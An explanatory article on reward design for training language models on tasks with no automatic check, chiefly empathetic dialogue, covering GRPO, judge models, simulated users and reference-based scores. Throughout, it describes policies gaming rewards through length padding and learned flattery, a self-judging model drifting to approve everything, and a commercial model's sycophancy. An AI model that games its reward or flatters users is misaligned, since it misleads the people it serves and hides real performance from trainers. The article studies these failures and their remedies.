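# Reward design for tasks without an automatic check: empathetic dialogue and reference-based rewards

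## Tasks with no automatic check, and how reinforcement learning is run on them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each reply they sample from it during training a rollout. Reward design is the choice of scoring procedure. The choice is simple for an arithmetic problem, because a program can compare the rollout's last line with the right answer. No program can check a message to a grieving person this way, so whoever trains the model has to base the reward on a second model acting as judge, a simulated user, or a comparison with a reply that a person or another model wrote beforehand.

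A task is verifiable if a program or a fixed answer key can show whether an answer is right, and non-verifiable otherwise, though most tasks fall between the two.

### From arithmetic to emotional support

For arithmetic and most competition mathematics, the reward is 1 if the rollout's answer equals the known answer and −1 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses this rule. Programming tasks use unit tests instead. Even tasks with an automatic check need some preparation. Because programs often misread formulas, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the problems so that every answer was a whole number. A problem whose answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c* became one that asks for *a* + *b* + *c*.

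Exam answers in ordinary prose are harder to check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. For college exam questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. They replaced the rule with a judge model, which received the question, an expert's answer and the end of the rollout, and returned 1 or 0. Two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, gave nearly the same marks. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects. Agreement this high suggests that an expert's answer leaves a judge few subjective decisions to make, though two models can agree and both be wrong.

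Other tasks can be partly verified. A prompt might demand a list with three entries, require that Paris appear somewhere in it and forbid the word "travel". In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turn such a prompt into a checklist, have a language model judge each item, and use the fraction satisfied as the reward, so a reply that meets two of the three demands gets 2/3. Averaging over items evens out some of the judge's mistakes, but it also rewards incomplete replies. Dash and colleagues tested the idea on instructions that a program could also check, so they could compare the learned reward with the program's results. Scores on the IFEval benchmark of instruction following rose by up to 11.1 points.

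A checklist can establish that a short story keeps to its word limit and includes the lighthouse the user asked for, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the story is good. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model on comparisons among its own replies, places creative writing and multi-turn dialogue at the non-verifiable end of the range of tasks because they have no reference answer and their quality depends on human preference. The reward for these tasks usually comes from a judge trained on people's choices between pairs of replies.

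Emotional support is even harder to check automatically. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot that received its empathy reward for beating a fixed reference reply. The paper classes both small talk and empathetic dialogue as non-verifiable, and treats empathetic dialogue as the harder of the two because its quality depends on one person's emotional state at one moment.

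Suppose a user writes that her dog died on Monday and that her sister says it was only a dog, and the policy produces three rollouts. Reply A expresses sympathy and asks what the dog was like, in two sentences. Reply B is a long list of coping steps: keep to a routine, sleep, make a photo album, look for a support group, see a professional if the sadness lasts. Reply C flatters the user for her unusually loving heart and condemns the sister as cruel. The trainers also have a reference response, R, which is a reply to the same prompt that they can use to compute rewards. R acknowledges that losing a pet hurts, that grief takes time and that other people do not always understand. It is competent but contains nothing specific to her dog. No answer key ranks these four replies, but the training algorithm requires a number for each rollout.

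### One training step

The algorithm in most of this work is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, or a variant of it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. A step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes a group of *G* rollouts. *G* was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*; for the dog it is 3. A program or a judge gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. The algorithm converts that reward into a group-relative advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

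$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a judge gives A a 7, B a 6 and C a 2, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.16. The advantages are +0.93 for A, +0.46 for B and −1.39 for C. The update makes A and B more probable and C less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply gets the same advantage, so if only one of the coping steps in B would help this user, the update also makes the useless ones more probable.

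Because of this division, scores of 5.2, 5.1 and 4.7 would have produced exactly the same advantages as 7, 6 and 2. This matters for soft tasks because a judge's slight preferences, which may be random, affect the policy as strongly as clear ones.

Subtracting the mean gives the policy a baseline, so a reply is reinforced only if it scores above the average for its group. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an extra model, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO does not need this model, which saves memory and computation. Both algorithms also clip each update, so once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%, raising it further within that step does not improve the objective.

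When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *DAPO* introduced a GRPO variant of the same name that drops such prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. In the team's own runs, adding this filter raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with a fixed group size, the filter is most likely to drop the hardest and easiest prompts, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty.

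Clipping limits a single step, but a policy can still travel a long way over thousands of steps. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it was at the outset, the starting model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the reply, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

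The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the replies that the policy writes. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less free to increase reward. Values in practice are small, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the work of Su and colleagues.

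DAPO omits the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, because a model learning long chains of mathematical reasoning has to move far from it. That argument does not carry over well to empathetic dialogue. DAPO's reward checks the final answer exactly, so wording cannot make a wrong answer score as correct. When the reward is a judge's opinion, a policy that drifts into unfamiliar text may find replies that score well for bad reasons, and keeping it close to the starting model is one of the few safeguards against this.

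### Two kinds of judge

A scalar reward model returns one number for one reply. To build one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The training data consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

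$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), for example, describes this training. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If reply A scores 4 and the reference R scores 3, the model predicts that a rater would prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 would raise that to about 88%.

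The formula would give the same prediction for scores of 104 and 103, because it uses only the gap between them. A score of 4 on its own therefore doesn't show how good a reply is. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the fit between relative scores and relative advantages as a point in the algorithm's favour. But a trainer cannot tell from scalar scores whether all three replies to the grieving user were poor.

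A more serious complaint, made in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), is that a model that scores without reasoning tends to learn surface features that correlate with people's choices. It might reward a mathematical solution for its detail rather than its correctness, or a condolence message for a stock phrase of sympathy that good and bad replies can both contain.

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which may be a score or a choice between two replies. Given A and B, it might write that the user has just had her grief belittled, that A invites her to talk about the dog, and that B ignores the sister's remark, and only then choose. A general-purpose chat model with a judging prompt can do much the same without special training, though *RightDiff* (2026) classes such prompted judges as a separate family. Zhang and colleagues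 trained their own generative judge instead of relying on a prompted one. They argue that a prompted judge's verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that a working prompt may stop working when the provider updates the model.

Written reasoning takes more computation than the single pass of a scalar model, and this extra computation is needed on every rollout. It also does not guarantee a fair judgment. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare pairs of texts, each pair in both orders, it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time.

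### Reward hacking: the case of length

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Length is the best-studied case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models with PPO and scalar reward models on three tasks: general questions, technical questions and assistant dialogues. On the general questions, average reply length grew from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted replies into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement at equal length accounted for 2% of the gain on general questions, 27% on dialogues and 53% on technical questions, where replies were already close to the length limit before training.

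Singhal and colleagues then dropped the learned reward and rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on general questions and 64% on dialogues, compared with 58% and 63% for the model trained on the learned reward. The raters were language models and may have favored longer replies, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer text than the length reward did, yet won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% on dialogues. The KL penalty seems to explain part of the difference, since without it the length-only reward fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents padding by repetition, so the policy has to reach its target length with fuller description.

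Those were 2023 models with seven billion parameters. Judges have improved a great deal since, but the bias persists. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote outputs 30% longer than policies whose reward came partly from fixed rules. In creative writing, Jia and colleagues found a second kind of padding, in which the model explains how well its text meets the request. Such explanation averaged 417 of 1,872 units per reply for a model trained on their scalar reward, and 58 of 1,292 for a model trained with their own method. Their method changed the training algorithm as well as the judge, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the judge.

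Longer replies are sometimes better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for length. Length becomes a reward hack when the extra words don't help the reader. A judge that has learned from technical questions to prefer answers with more steps will apply the same preference to replies to the grieving user, which will raise reply B's score.

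The most direct remedy is a length penalty. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) subtracts an amount that grows once the answer passes a set length and levels off at 1. Another remedy is to keep the model closer to its starting point by raising the KL coefficient. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, replies to general questions averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but simulated raters preferred them to the replies from ordinary training only 45% of the time. A length penalty also addresses only length, so it would lower B's score but not C's, since flattery adds little length.

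Reward hacking can occur through changes in the judge as well as in the replies. Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, so each update to the policy also changed the judge. The judge drifted towards approving nearly everything. Measured reward rose while accuracy on IFEval, which a program could check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Empathetic dialogue has no comparable automatic check to reveal such a decline.

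### Why empathetic dialogue is a hard case

Many different replies to the grieving user would be good. Reply A asks about the dog. Another might respond to the sister's remark without attacking her, and a third might ask whether the user would rather talk or think about something else for an hour. These replies share almost no wording, so a reward cannot be based on distance from a single correct answer, as it can when the answer is an integer.

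Good replies also differ from one user to the next. Zhang and colleagues observe that a message that feels natural to an expressive person may seem intrusive to someone who keeps others at a distance. One user welcomes a question about what the dog was like, while another would rather keep that to herself. Zhang and colleagues argue that hiring people to rate the replies does not solve this problem, because raters who try to judge on the user's behalf slip into judging by their own preferences.

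Suppose half the raters strongly prefer reply A to reply B and the other half strongly prefer B to A. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices are equal, so the predicted preference is 50%, the same as if the raters could not tell the replies apart. The policy then learns nothing about when to ask and when to advise.

Zhang and colleagues also reject asking users what they want, on the ground that people lack stable or accurate insight into their own emotional needs. They give the hypothetical example of a user who claims to like warm, enthusiastic replies but, during a period of heavy stress, would be better served by a calm assistant with practical advice. Their judge therefore infers the user's needs from the recent conversation. This inference can be wrong, as the user's own report can, and may or may not be an improvement on it.

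Her reaction to the reply itself is no safer a guide. Her sister has just called her dog "only a dog", so she may well rate reply C the highest of the three, and an update based on that rating would train the policy to flatter.

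## Scoring empathetic replies without a reference

Most rewards for empathetic dialogue that work without a reference response rely on an estimate of the user's approval, which looks like a poor basis for a reward if the grieving user might rate flattery highest. Either a model simulates the user and outputs how she feels after each reply, or a judge predicts how she would react to it. The approach goes back at least to *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023), which used reinforcement learning to train SUPPORTER, a system that chose among specialised components at each turn to improve the user's mood over the conversation.

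### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", trains a model by having it talk to simulated users. It builds on SAGE, an existing test of emotional skill in which a language model plays a person with a problem. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a wish hidden from the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, plays all the users.

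Every reply from the policy sets off two steps. First, DeepSeek-V3 receives the persona, the story, the conversation so far and the user's current emotion score, a number from 0 to 100. It writes down what the reply was trying to convey, whether that serves the hidden wish, what the user thinks and how she feels, and it ends with a change in the score between −10 and +10. Then, with the new score and these notes in its prompt, it writes the user's next message. A user who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose score falls very low breaks off. With $e_T$ for the score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation is

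$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Suppose the user whose dog died starts with a score of 50 and secretly wants someone to listen. Reply A might raise the score by 7, while reply B, which lists coping steps, might lower it by 5. If the conversation that opened with A ends at 85, its reward is 0.85.

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others, which they call the Sentient Benchmark. They ran PPO and GRPO, each with and without an instruction to reason in writing before every reply. In the runs with reasoning, which they call "thinking", a reply without the reasoning block received no reward. In the table below, a success is a conversation in which the user reached 100, and a failure is one that ended below 10. The last column gives the score on small talk, which was not part of the training.

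| Training | Reasons first | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | no | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | yes | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | no | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best model scored close to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which got 79.9. On small talk it scored much lower, at 62.1 compared with GPT-4o's 80.9. Training only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6%, and the IFEval score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

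Reasoning before replying raised the score by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. A language model also rated five skills from 1 to 5. The PPO model that reasoned had the advantage in empathic depth (3.56) and insight into the user's underlying need (3.44), while the PPO model that answered directly did best at crafting solutions (3.77). According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, models without the reasoning step tend to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

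They also conclude that GRPO is steadier and that PPO can reach a higher ceiling. The evidence for the higher ceiling is weak, because on 30 test conversations tracked during training, GRPO with reasoning peaked at 83.8 and PPO with reasoning at 79.7, the opposite of their order in the table. The evidence that GRPO is steadier is clearer, since PPO without reasoning collapsed during training and GRPO did not.

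### Credit for single turns and steps

RLVER's reward covers a whole conversation. If the policy opens with reply A and spoils things three turns later with a lecture, the good reply and the lecture share one score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, a method also known as MAPO, score each turn separately. (The same lead authors wrote *Echo-N1*.) Their simulated user comes from EMPA, a benchmark in which a judge tracks three unmet needs: for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, or roughly to be understood, to be comforted and to be helped forward. The three needs are coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*, and at the origin the user needs nothing more. The reward for turn *t* is the distance by which the reply moved her towards that point:

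$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

A user at (3, 4, 0) is at distance 5 from the origin. If a reply shows that the policy has understood what happened and moves her to (0, 4, 0), the distance falls to 4 and the reply gets a reward of 1. The reward is the drop in distance because scoring the distance itself, though simpler, would give a careless reply late in a good conversation a high score for the progress made in earlier turns.

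Some replies help the user only later in the conversation. Asking what the dog was like may not help her at first but may then get her talking. MICA therefore also computes a return for each turn, which is the sum of that turn's reward and all later rewards, with the later ones discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn. If the question has a reward of 0 and the next two turns have rewards of 1 and 2, its return is 0 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.9025 × 2, or about 2.76.

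A turn's return is hard to compare across conversations. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, but by the second turn each simulated user has answered a different message, so the conversations no longer match. MICA compares a turn's return with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations, compares its immediate reward with those of every turn in the group, and averages the two results. This is an approximation, because the user may be much calmer at the fourth turn of one conversation than at the fourth turn of another. It still worked better than giving each conversation one score. MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, while GRPO with the sum of the same turn rewards raised it only to 28.2.

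Rewards can also score the reasoning behind a single reply. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the policy analyse the conversation so far, infer the user's emotional state and pick a strategy before it answers. A trained reward model gives 0.5 for each of these three steps it accepts. The reply earns a final 0.5 if it is at least as good as a reference response, so only the steps are scored without a reference. One reason to reward the steps is that the training data's annotators agreed more on whether a step was correct than on which of two replies was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 versus 0.56).

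The reward model was much less reliable than the labellers. It caught 67% of the faulty analyses, but only 43% of the wrong strategies and 30% of the misread emotions, so a policy that misreads the grieving user as angry would usually still get its half point.

### Repeatable scores and valid scores

Wang, Ma and colleagues call their emotion reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the persona, the story and the conversation. It is not verifiable in the sense used for arithmetic, since no program or answer key can show that a change of +7 was right. Anyone can trace how the score was reached, and the same model gives the same score for the same text under fixed settings, but this repeatability does not show that the score is accurate.

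The argument for SAGE's validity is that its scores correlate strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire, and with ratings of empathy in single utterances. These correlations support using the score to compare models that have never trained on it. They are weaker support for using it as a training reward, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including features that had little to do with it before, as happened with length in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues.

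Scores in RLVER depend on the character of the simulated user. The ordinary user can respond well to general encouragement that misses its wish altogether. Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more reserved user, which hides its wish more strictly and responds well only to replies that address it. When they tested the best model on the reserved users, its score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6.

Training on the reserved users did not fix this. The resulting model scored 66.4 with ordinary users and 44.7 with reserved ones, both lower than the first model's scores. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a user who seldom reacts gives a weak policy too little to learn from. If they are right, making the simulated user harder to please will not necessarily produce a better model.

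A related objection is that DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and scores the user's feelings in both training and the final test. If it scores some phrase too highly, training will teach the model to use that phrase, and the test will reward it too. *Echo-N1* raises the same objection to simulated users that score themselves.

One possible defence of combining the two roles is that the same hidden wish determines what the user feels and what she writes next. With separate models, one could write a grateful message while the other recorded that she was hurt. Wang, Ma and colleagues also argue that a wide range of personas and wishes makes it harder to exploit any one preference, and they point out that their models did not raise their scores by writing more. For most of its training, the GRPO model that reasoned first wrote less than its counterpart. This is evidence against padding, but reply length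 would not show whether the model relied on a favourite phrase.

MICA partly tests whether the result depends on the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with three different judge models and kept the model playing the user fixed. For any one policy, the final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points across judges, which is small compared with the gain of 42.5. The result therefore does not depend on the quirks of one judge, though it could depend on quirks that all three share.

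Gains are much smaller on tests outside the simulator. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival reward in *PERM*, ran the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a separate test of emotional intelligence. It scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 before training. The untrained model scored 61.6 when they ran it eight times and kept its best score. The same training had raised the model's score on the Sentient Benchmark by almost 66 points. Similarly, MICA's gain was 42.5 points on EMPA but 1.3 on EQ-Bench, an earlier test in the same series as EQ-Bench3, where the other models that Zhang and colleagues trained gained between 1.7 and 4.2.

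These comparisons are limited because the scales differ, a language model also judges EQ-Bench3, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues were promoting a competing method. But a general improvement in empathy should have shown up more clearly, so much of what these policies learned is probably specific to the simulated users they trained with.

### Approval and benefit

Even a perfect simulation of the user's feelings could reward flattery. If reply C makes her feel vindicated, an accurate simulator reports a larger rise in mood for C than for A, so training favours C, just as it would with her own ratings. The reward doesn't account for whether the sister was cruel or whether the user will want to be on speaking terms with her next month.

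RLVER's scenarios include some cases of this by construction. In 66 of the 500, the user's hidden wish is to hear that she was not at fault, and in 57 it is to receive sincere praise for something she did. The simulated user therefore rewards agreement or praise in roughly a quarter of the training scenarios, whatever the facts of her story. In another 132, she wants help to reflect on her own part in what happened, or a critical analysis of it, so flattery should fail. RLVER thus rewards giving users what they want rather than flattery in general. This is harmless when they want to be heard, but less so when they want to be told they were not at fault.

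During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common in the policy's replies, while advice stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow problem-solving to authentic empathy, but the replies of a policy that had learned to please would shift in the same way.

This failure has occurred in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reinforcement learning reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

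Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found a related result without using a reward. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), they trained five models on examples of warmer replies. The models then made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. This suggests that training for warmth can make a model less candid whatever the training method, so a reward for warmth alone risks the same effect. However, the study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, so it does not show that reinforcement learning causes flattery.

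Benefit can also increase without a matching rise in approval. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) scores emotional support by how much the user's emotion improves and how feasible her plan of action is. After reinforcement learning, the feasibility score rose from 2.36 to 2.68, while the emotion score barely moved. A reward based only on mood would have recorded almost no progress. A feasible plan doesn't guarantee benefit either, but it is closer than a better mood to something the user can still use the next day.

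PEER's results are a smaller warning against judging replies only by users' mood. Its policy grew repetitive late in training, so Wang, Liu and colleagues added a rule that cuts the reward of a reply resembling the others in its group or the conversation so far. With the rule, the average final mood of simulated users in SAGE rose from 73.5 to 85.1, but the safety rating on a separate benchmark fell from 96.3 to 91.6.

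### Judging the reply from outside

One way round the user's approval is to leave her feelings out of the reward. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, work with long Chinese posts to counselling sites and reward answers for fitting the post. They first train an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that the similarity of two texts can be computed as a cosine. Its training data pair each post *q* with a counsellor's answer $a^+$ and with a bad answer $a^-$, such as a stock phrase, a reply with the wrong emotion or an answer to some other post. The loss to minimise is

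$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(E(q), E(a^-)) - \cos(E(q), E(a^+)) + m\big)$$

where *E* is the embedding. The loss reaches zero once the good answer is closer to the post than the bad one by a margin of *m*. During reinforcement learning the counsellor's answer is no longer needed. A rollout earns 1 if its similarity to the post exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, plus 1 if it follows a prescribed format with four layers of reasoning.

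The threshold erases score differences among replies that pass it. With a threshold of 0.70, replies A, B and C, which score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.75, all earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The measure also has no specific way to detect flattery. Reply C discusses the dog, the grief and the sister, so it is as relevant as A.

PERM keeps the user's reaction as one of three scores. Its design follows the Empathy Cycle, a psychological theory Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1981, in which a supporter takes in what another person feels and expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it. The policy writes a private analysis of the user's state and then a reply. One judge scores the analysis for "resonation", or how well it grasps the user's feelings and their causes. A second scores the reply for expression, and a third takes the user's place and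 scores how the reply would come across. GPT-4o-mini serves as all three judges, with different criteria for each. PERM combines the scores, each between 0 and 1, using their harmonic mean, which a single low score lowers sharply.

A fourth judge, the bystander, ignores empathy and looks for padding, repetition, errors and flattery. Its score only ever subtracts:

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{bys}} - 1)$$

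Suppose reply A gets 0.8 from each of the first three judges and 1.0 from the bystander. Its reward is 0.8. Reply C flatters the user but follows an equally good analysis, since a policy can understand a user well and still flatter her. It gets 0.8 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and 1.0 for reception, for a harmonic mean of 0.86. Without the bystander, C gets the higher reward. If the bystander gives C a 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the value Wang, Zheng and colleagues used, C's reward drops to 0.56. With λ at 0.1, the two replies would be practically tied.

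In training, when the bystander was weak or absent, the policy drifted into replies the paper describes as ingratiating or fawning. Removing the bystander raised the warmth score on EQ-Bench3 from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered the overall score from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. This is direct evidence that a reward for empathy can produce flattery during training, and that a separate penalty can restrain it. The right strength for the penalty is less certain, because overall scores for λ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 were within 0.4 points of each other.

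The judge of the private analysis contributed the most. Without it, the overall score fell to 62.3, the same as for a policy trained with a general-purpose scalar reward model. Removing the judge that stands in for the user lowered the score by only one point. For PERM, at least, checking whether the policy had understood the user mattered more than predicting whether the user would be pleased.

Unlike RLVER, PERM and Empathy-R1 tested their models with human readers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed 68 people pairs of replies and report that they preferred PERM's about 70% of the time. That figure is close to the result on the harder scenarios, taken from EQ-Bench3, where PERM beat the policy trained with the general reward model 72.2% of the time on handling the situation well. Its win rates were lower on simpler scenarios from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional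 events. There it won 62.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, and 50.0% of comparisons on empathy with the policy trained with the general reward model. The margins of error are around ten percentage points.

Yao and colleagues had 20 people rank the answers of six models to 100 posts. Their own model came first 44.3% of the time on posts from their own collection, and the runner-up 16.3%, about what chance would give. On an older collection the lead was narrower, 37.5% to 28.0%. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model was also trained on 200 worked examples whose reasoning a psychology professional had vetted. The only comparison that separates the two effects uses overlap with human answers, a poor measure when many different answers would be good.

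In both studies the judges were members of the public reading about someone else's trouble. Because they had no personal reason to stay angry with the sister, they would probably notice the flattery in reply C more easily than the user would. But their choices show which reply reads well to an outsider. Neither study followed people who had asked for support to find out whether the reply had helped them.

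## Rewarding closeness to a reference, and judging with one at hand

A trainer who has a reference response such as R can use it in four ways. The trainer can give a rollout more reward the closer it is to R. A judge can read R alongside two rollouts before choosing between them. A language model can write criteria based on R, which a judge then checks in each rollout. Finally, the trainer can reward a rollout only if the judge prefers it to the reference, as in *Echo-N1*.

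The choice matters most when a good rollout does something the reference does not. Reply A asks what the dog was like, and R asks nothing. A's question can lower A's reward, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how the trainer uses R.

### Matching the reference's level of empathy

A rollout can resemble R in manner without sharing its words. EmpRL, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, rewards this kind of resemblance. Its reward relies on three classifiers, which Ma and colleagues trained on about 3,000 posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. Each classifier labels a reply as "no", "weak" or "strong" on one of three qualities: emotional reaction, such as warmth or concern; interpretation, which means showing an understanding of what the person is going through; and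 exploration, which means asking about things the person has not said.

During training, the classifiers read both the reference and the rollout. With $l_i$ for the level that classifier *i* finds in the reference and $\hat{l}_i$ for its prediction on the rollout, the reward is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{CrossEntropy}(\hat{l}_i, l_i)\Big)$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier, applied to the rollout, assigns to the reference's level. The reward is therefore the product of three probabilities, one from each classifier, and it reaches 1 only when all three are 1.

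R shows concern and some understanding, but its level of exploration is "no". Suppose the classifiers give R's three levels probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for reply A, where the last is low because A asks a question. A's reward is the product, 0.04. If the probabilities for reply C, which flatters the user and asks nothing, are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, C earns 0.27. This reward penalizes a reply for showing more empathy than the reference, just as it does for showing less.

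Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 220 million parameters on EmpatheticDialogues, then trained it with PPO. Agreement with the references' empathy levels rose from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100 after PPO. The same classifiers computed the reward and this score, so an increase was to be expected.

The human ratings are more informative. A model can match the references less closely and still seem more empathetic to readers. GPT-3.5, prompted with two examples, matched the references' levels less closely than EmpRL, at 64.8, but three raters from the research team gave it 4.19 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.73 for EmpRL. In direct comparisons with GPT-3.5, EmpRL won 10% of the time, lost 44% and tied the rest. GPT-3.5 was far larger and had more training, so the reward may still have helped the smaller model. The raters did not compare EmpRL with the same T5 model before reinforcement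 learning, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of the reward.

### Matching the reference's words

A cheaper way to measure resemblance is to count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the sequences of one to four words that a text shares with a reference. For a rollout *y* and a reference *z*,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-|z|/|y|}\big)\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

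where $p_n$ is the share of the rollout's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, the weights $w_n$ are usually ¼ each, and |*y*| and |*z*| are the lengths of the two texts. A word that occurs once in the reference counts only once, however often the rollout repeats it. The factor in front lowers the score of a rollout that is shorter than the reference.

Suppose R is "Losing a pet hurts. Grief takes time, and other people do not always understand." Reply A is "I am so sorry about your dog. What was he like?" It shares no words with R, so it scores zero, or slightly more with the small correction that many implementations add. Reply C is "Losing a pet hurts, and your sister is cruel. Other people do not always understand a heart like yours." It shares 11 of its 19 words with R, along with 8 of 18 pairs, 6 of 17 triples and 4 of 16 sequences of four, so it scores 0.39. The flattering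 reply outscores the good one because it reuses R's phrases.

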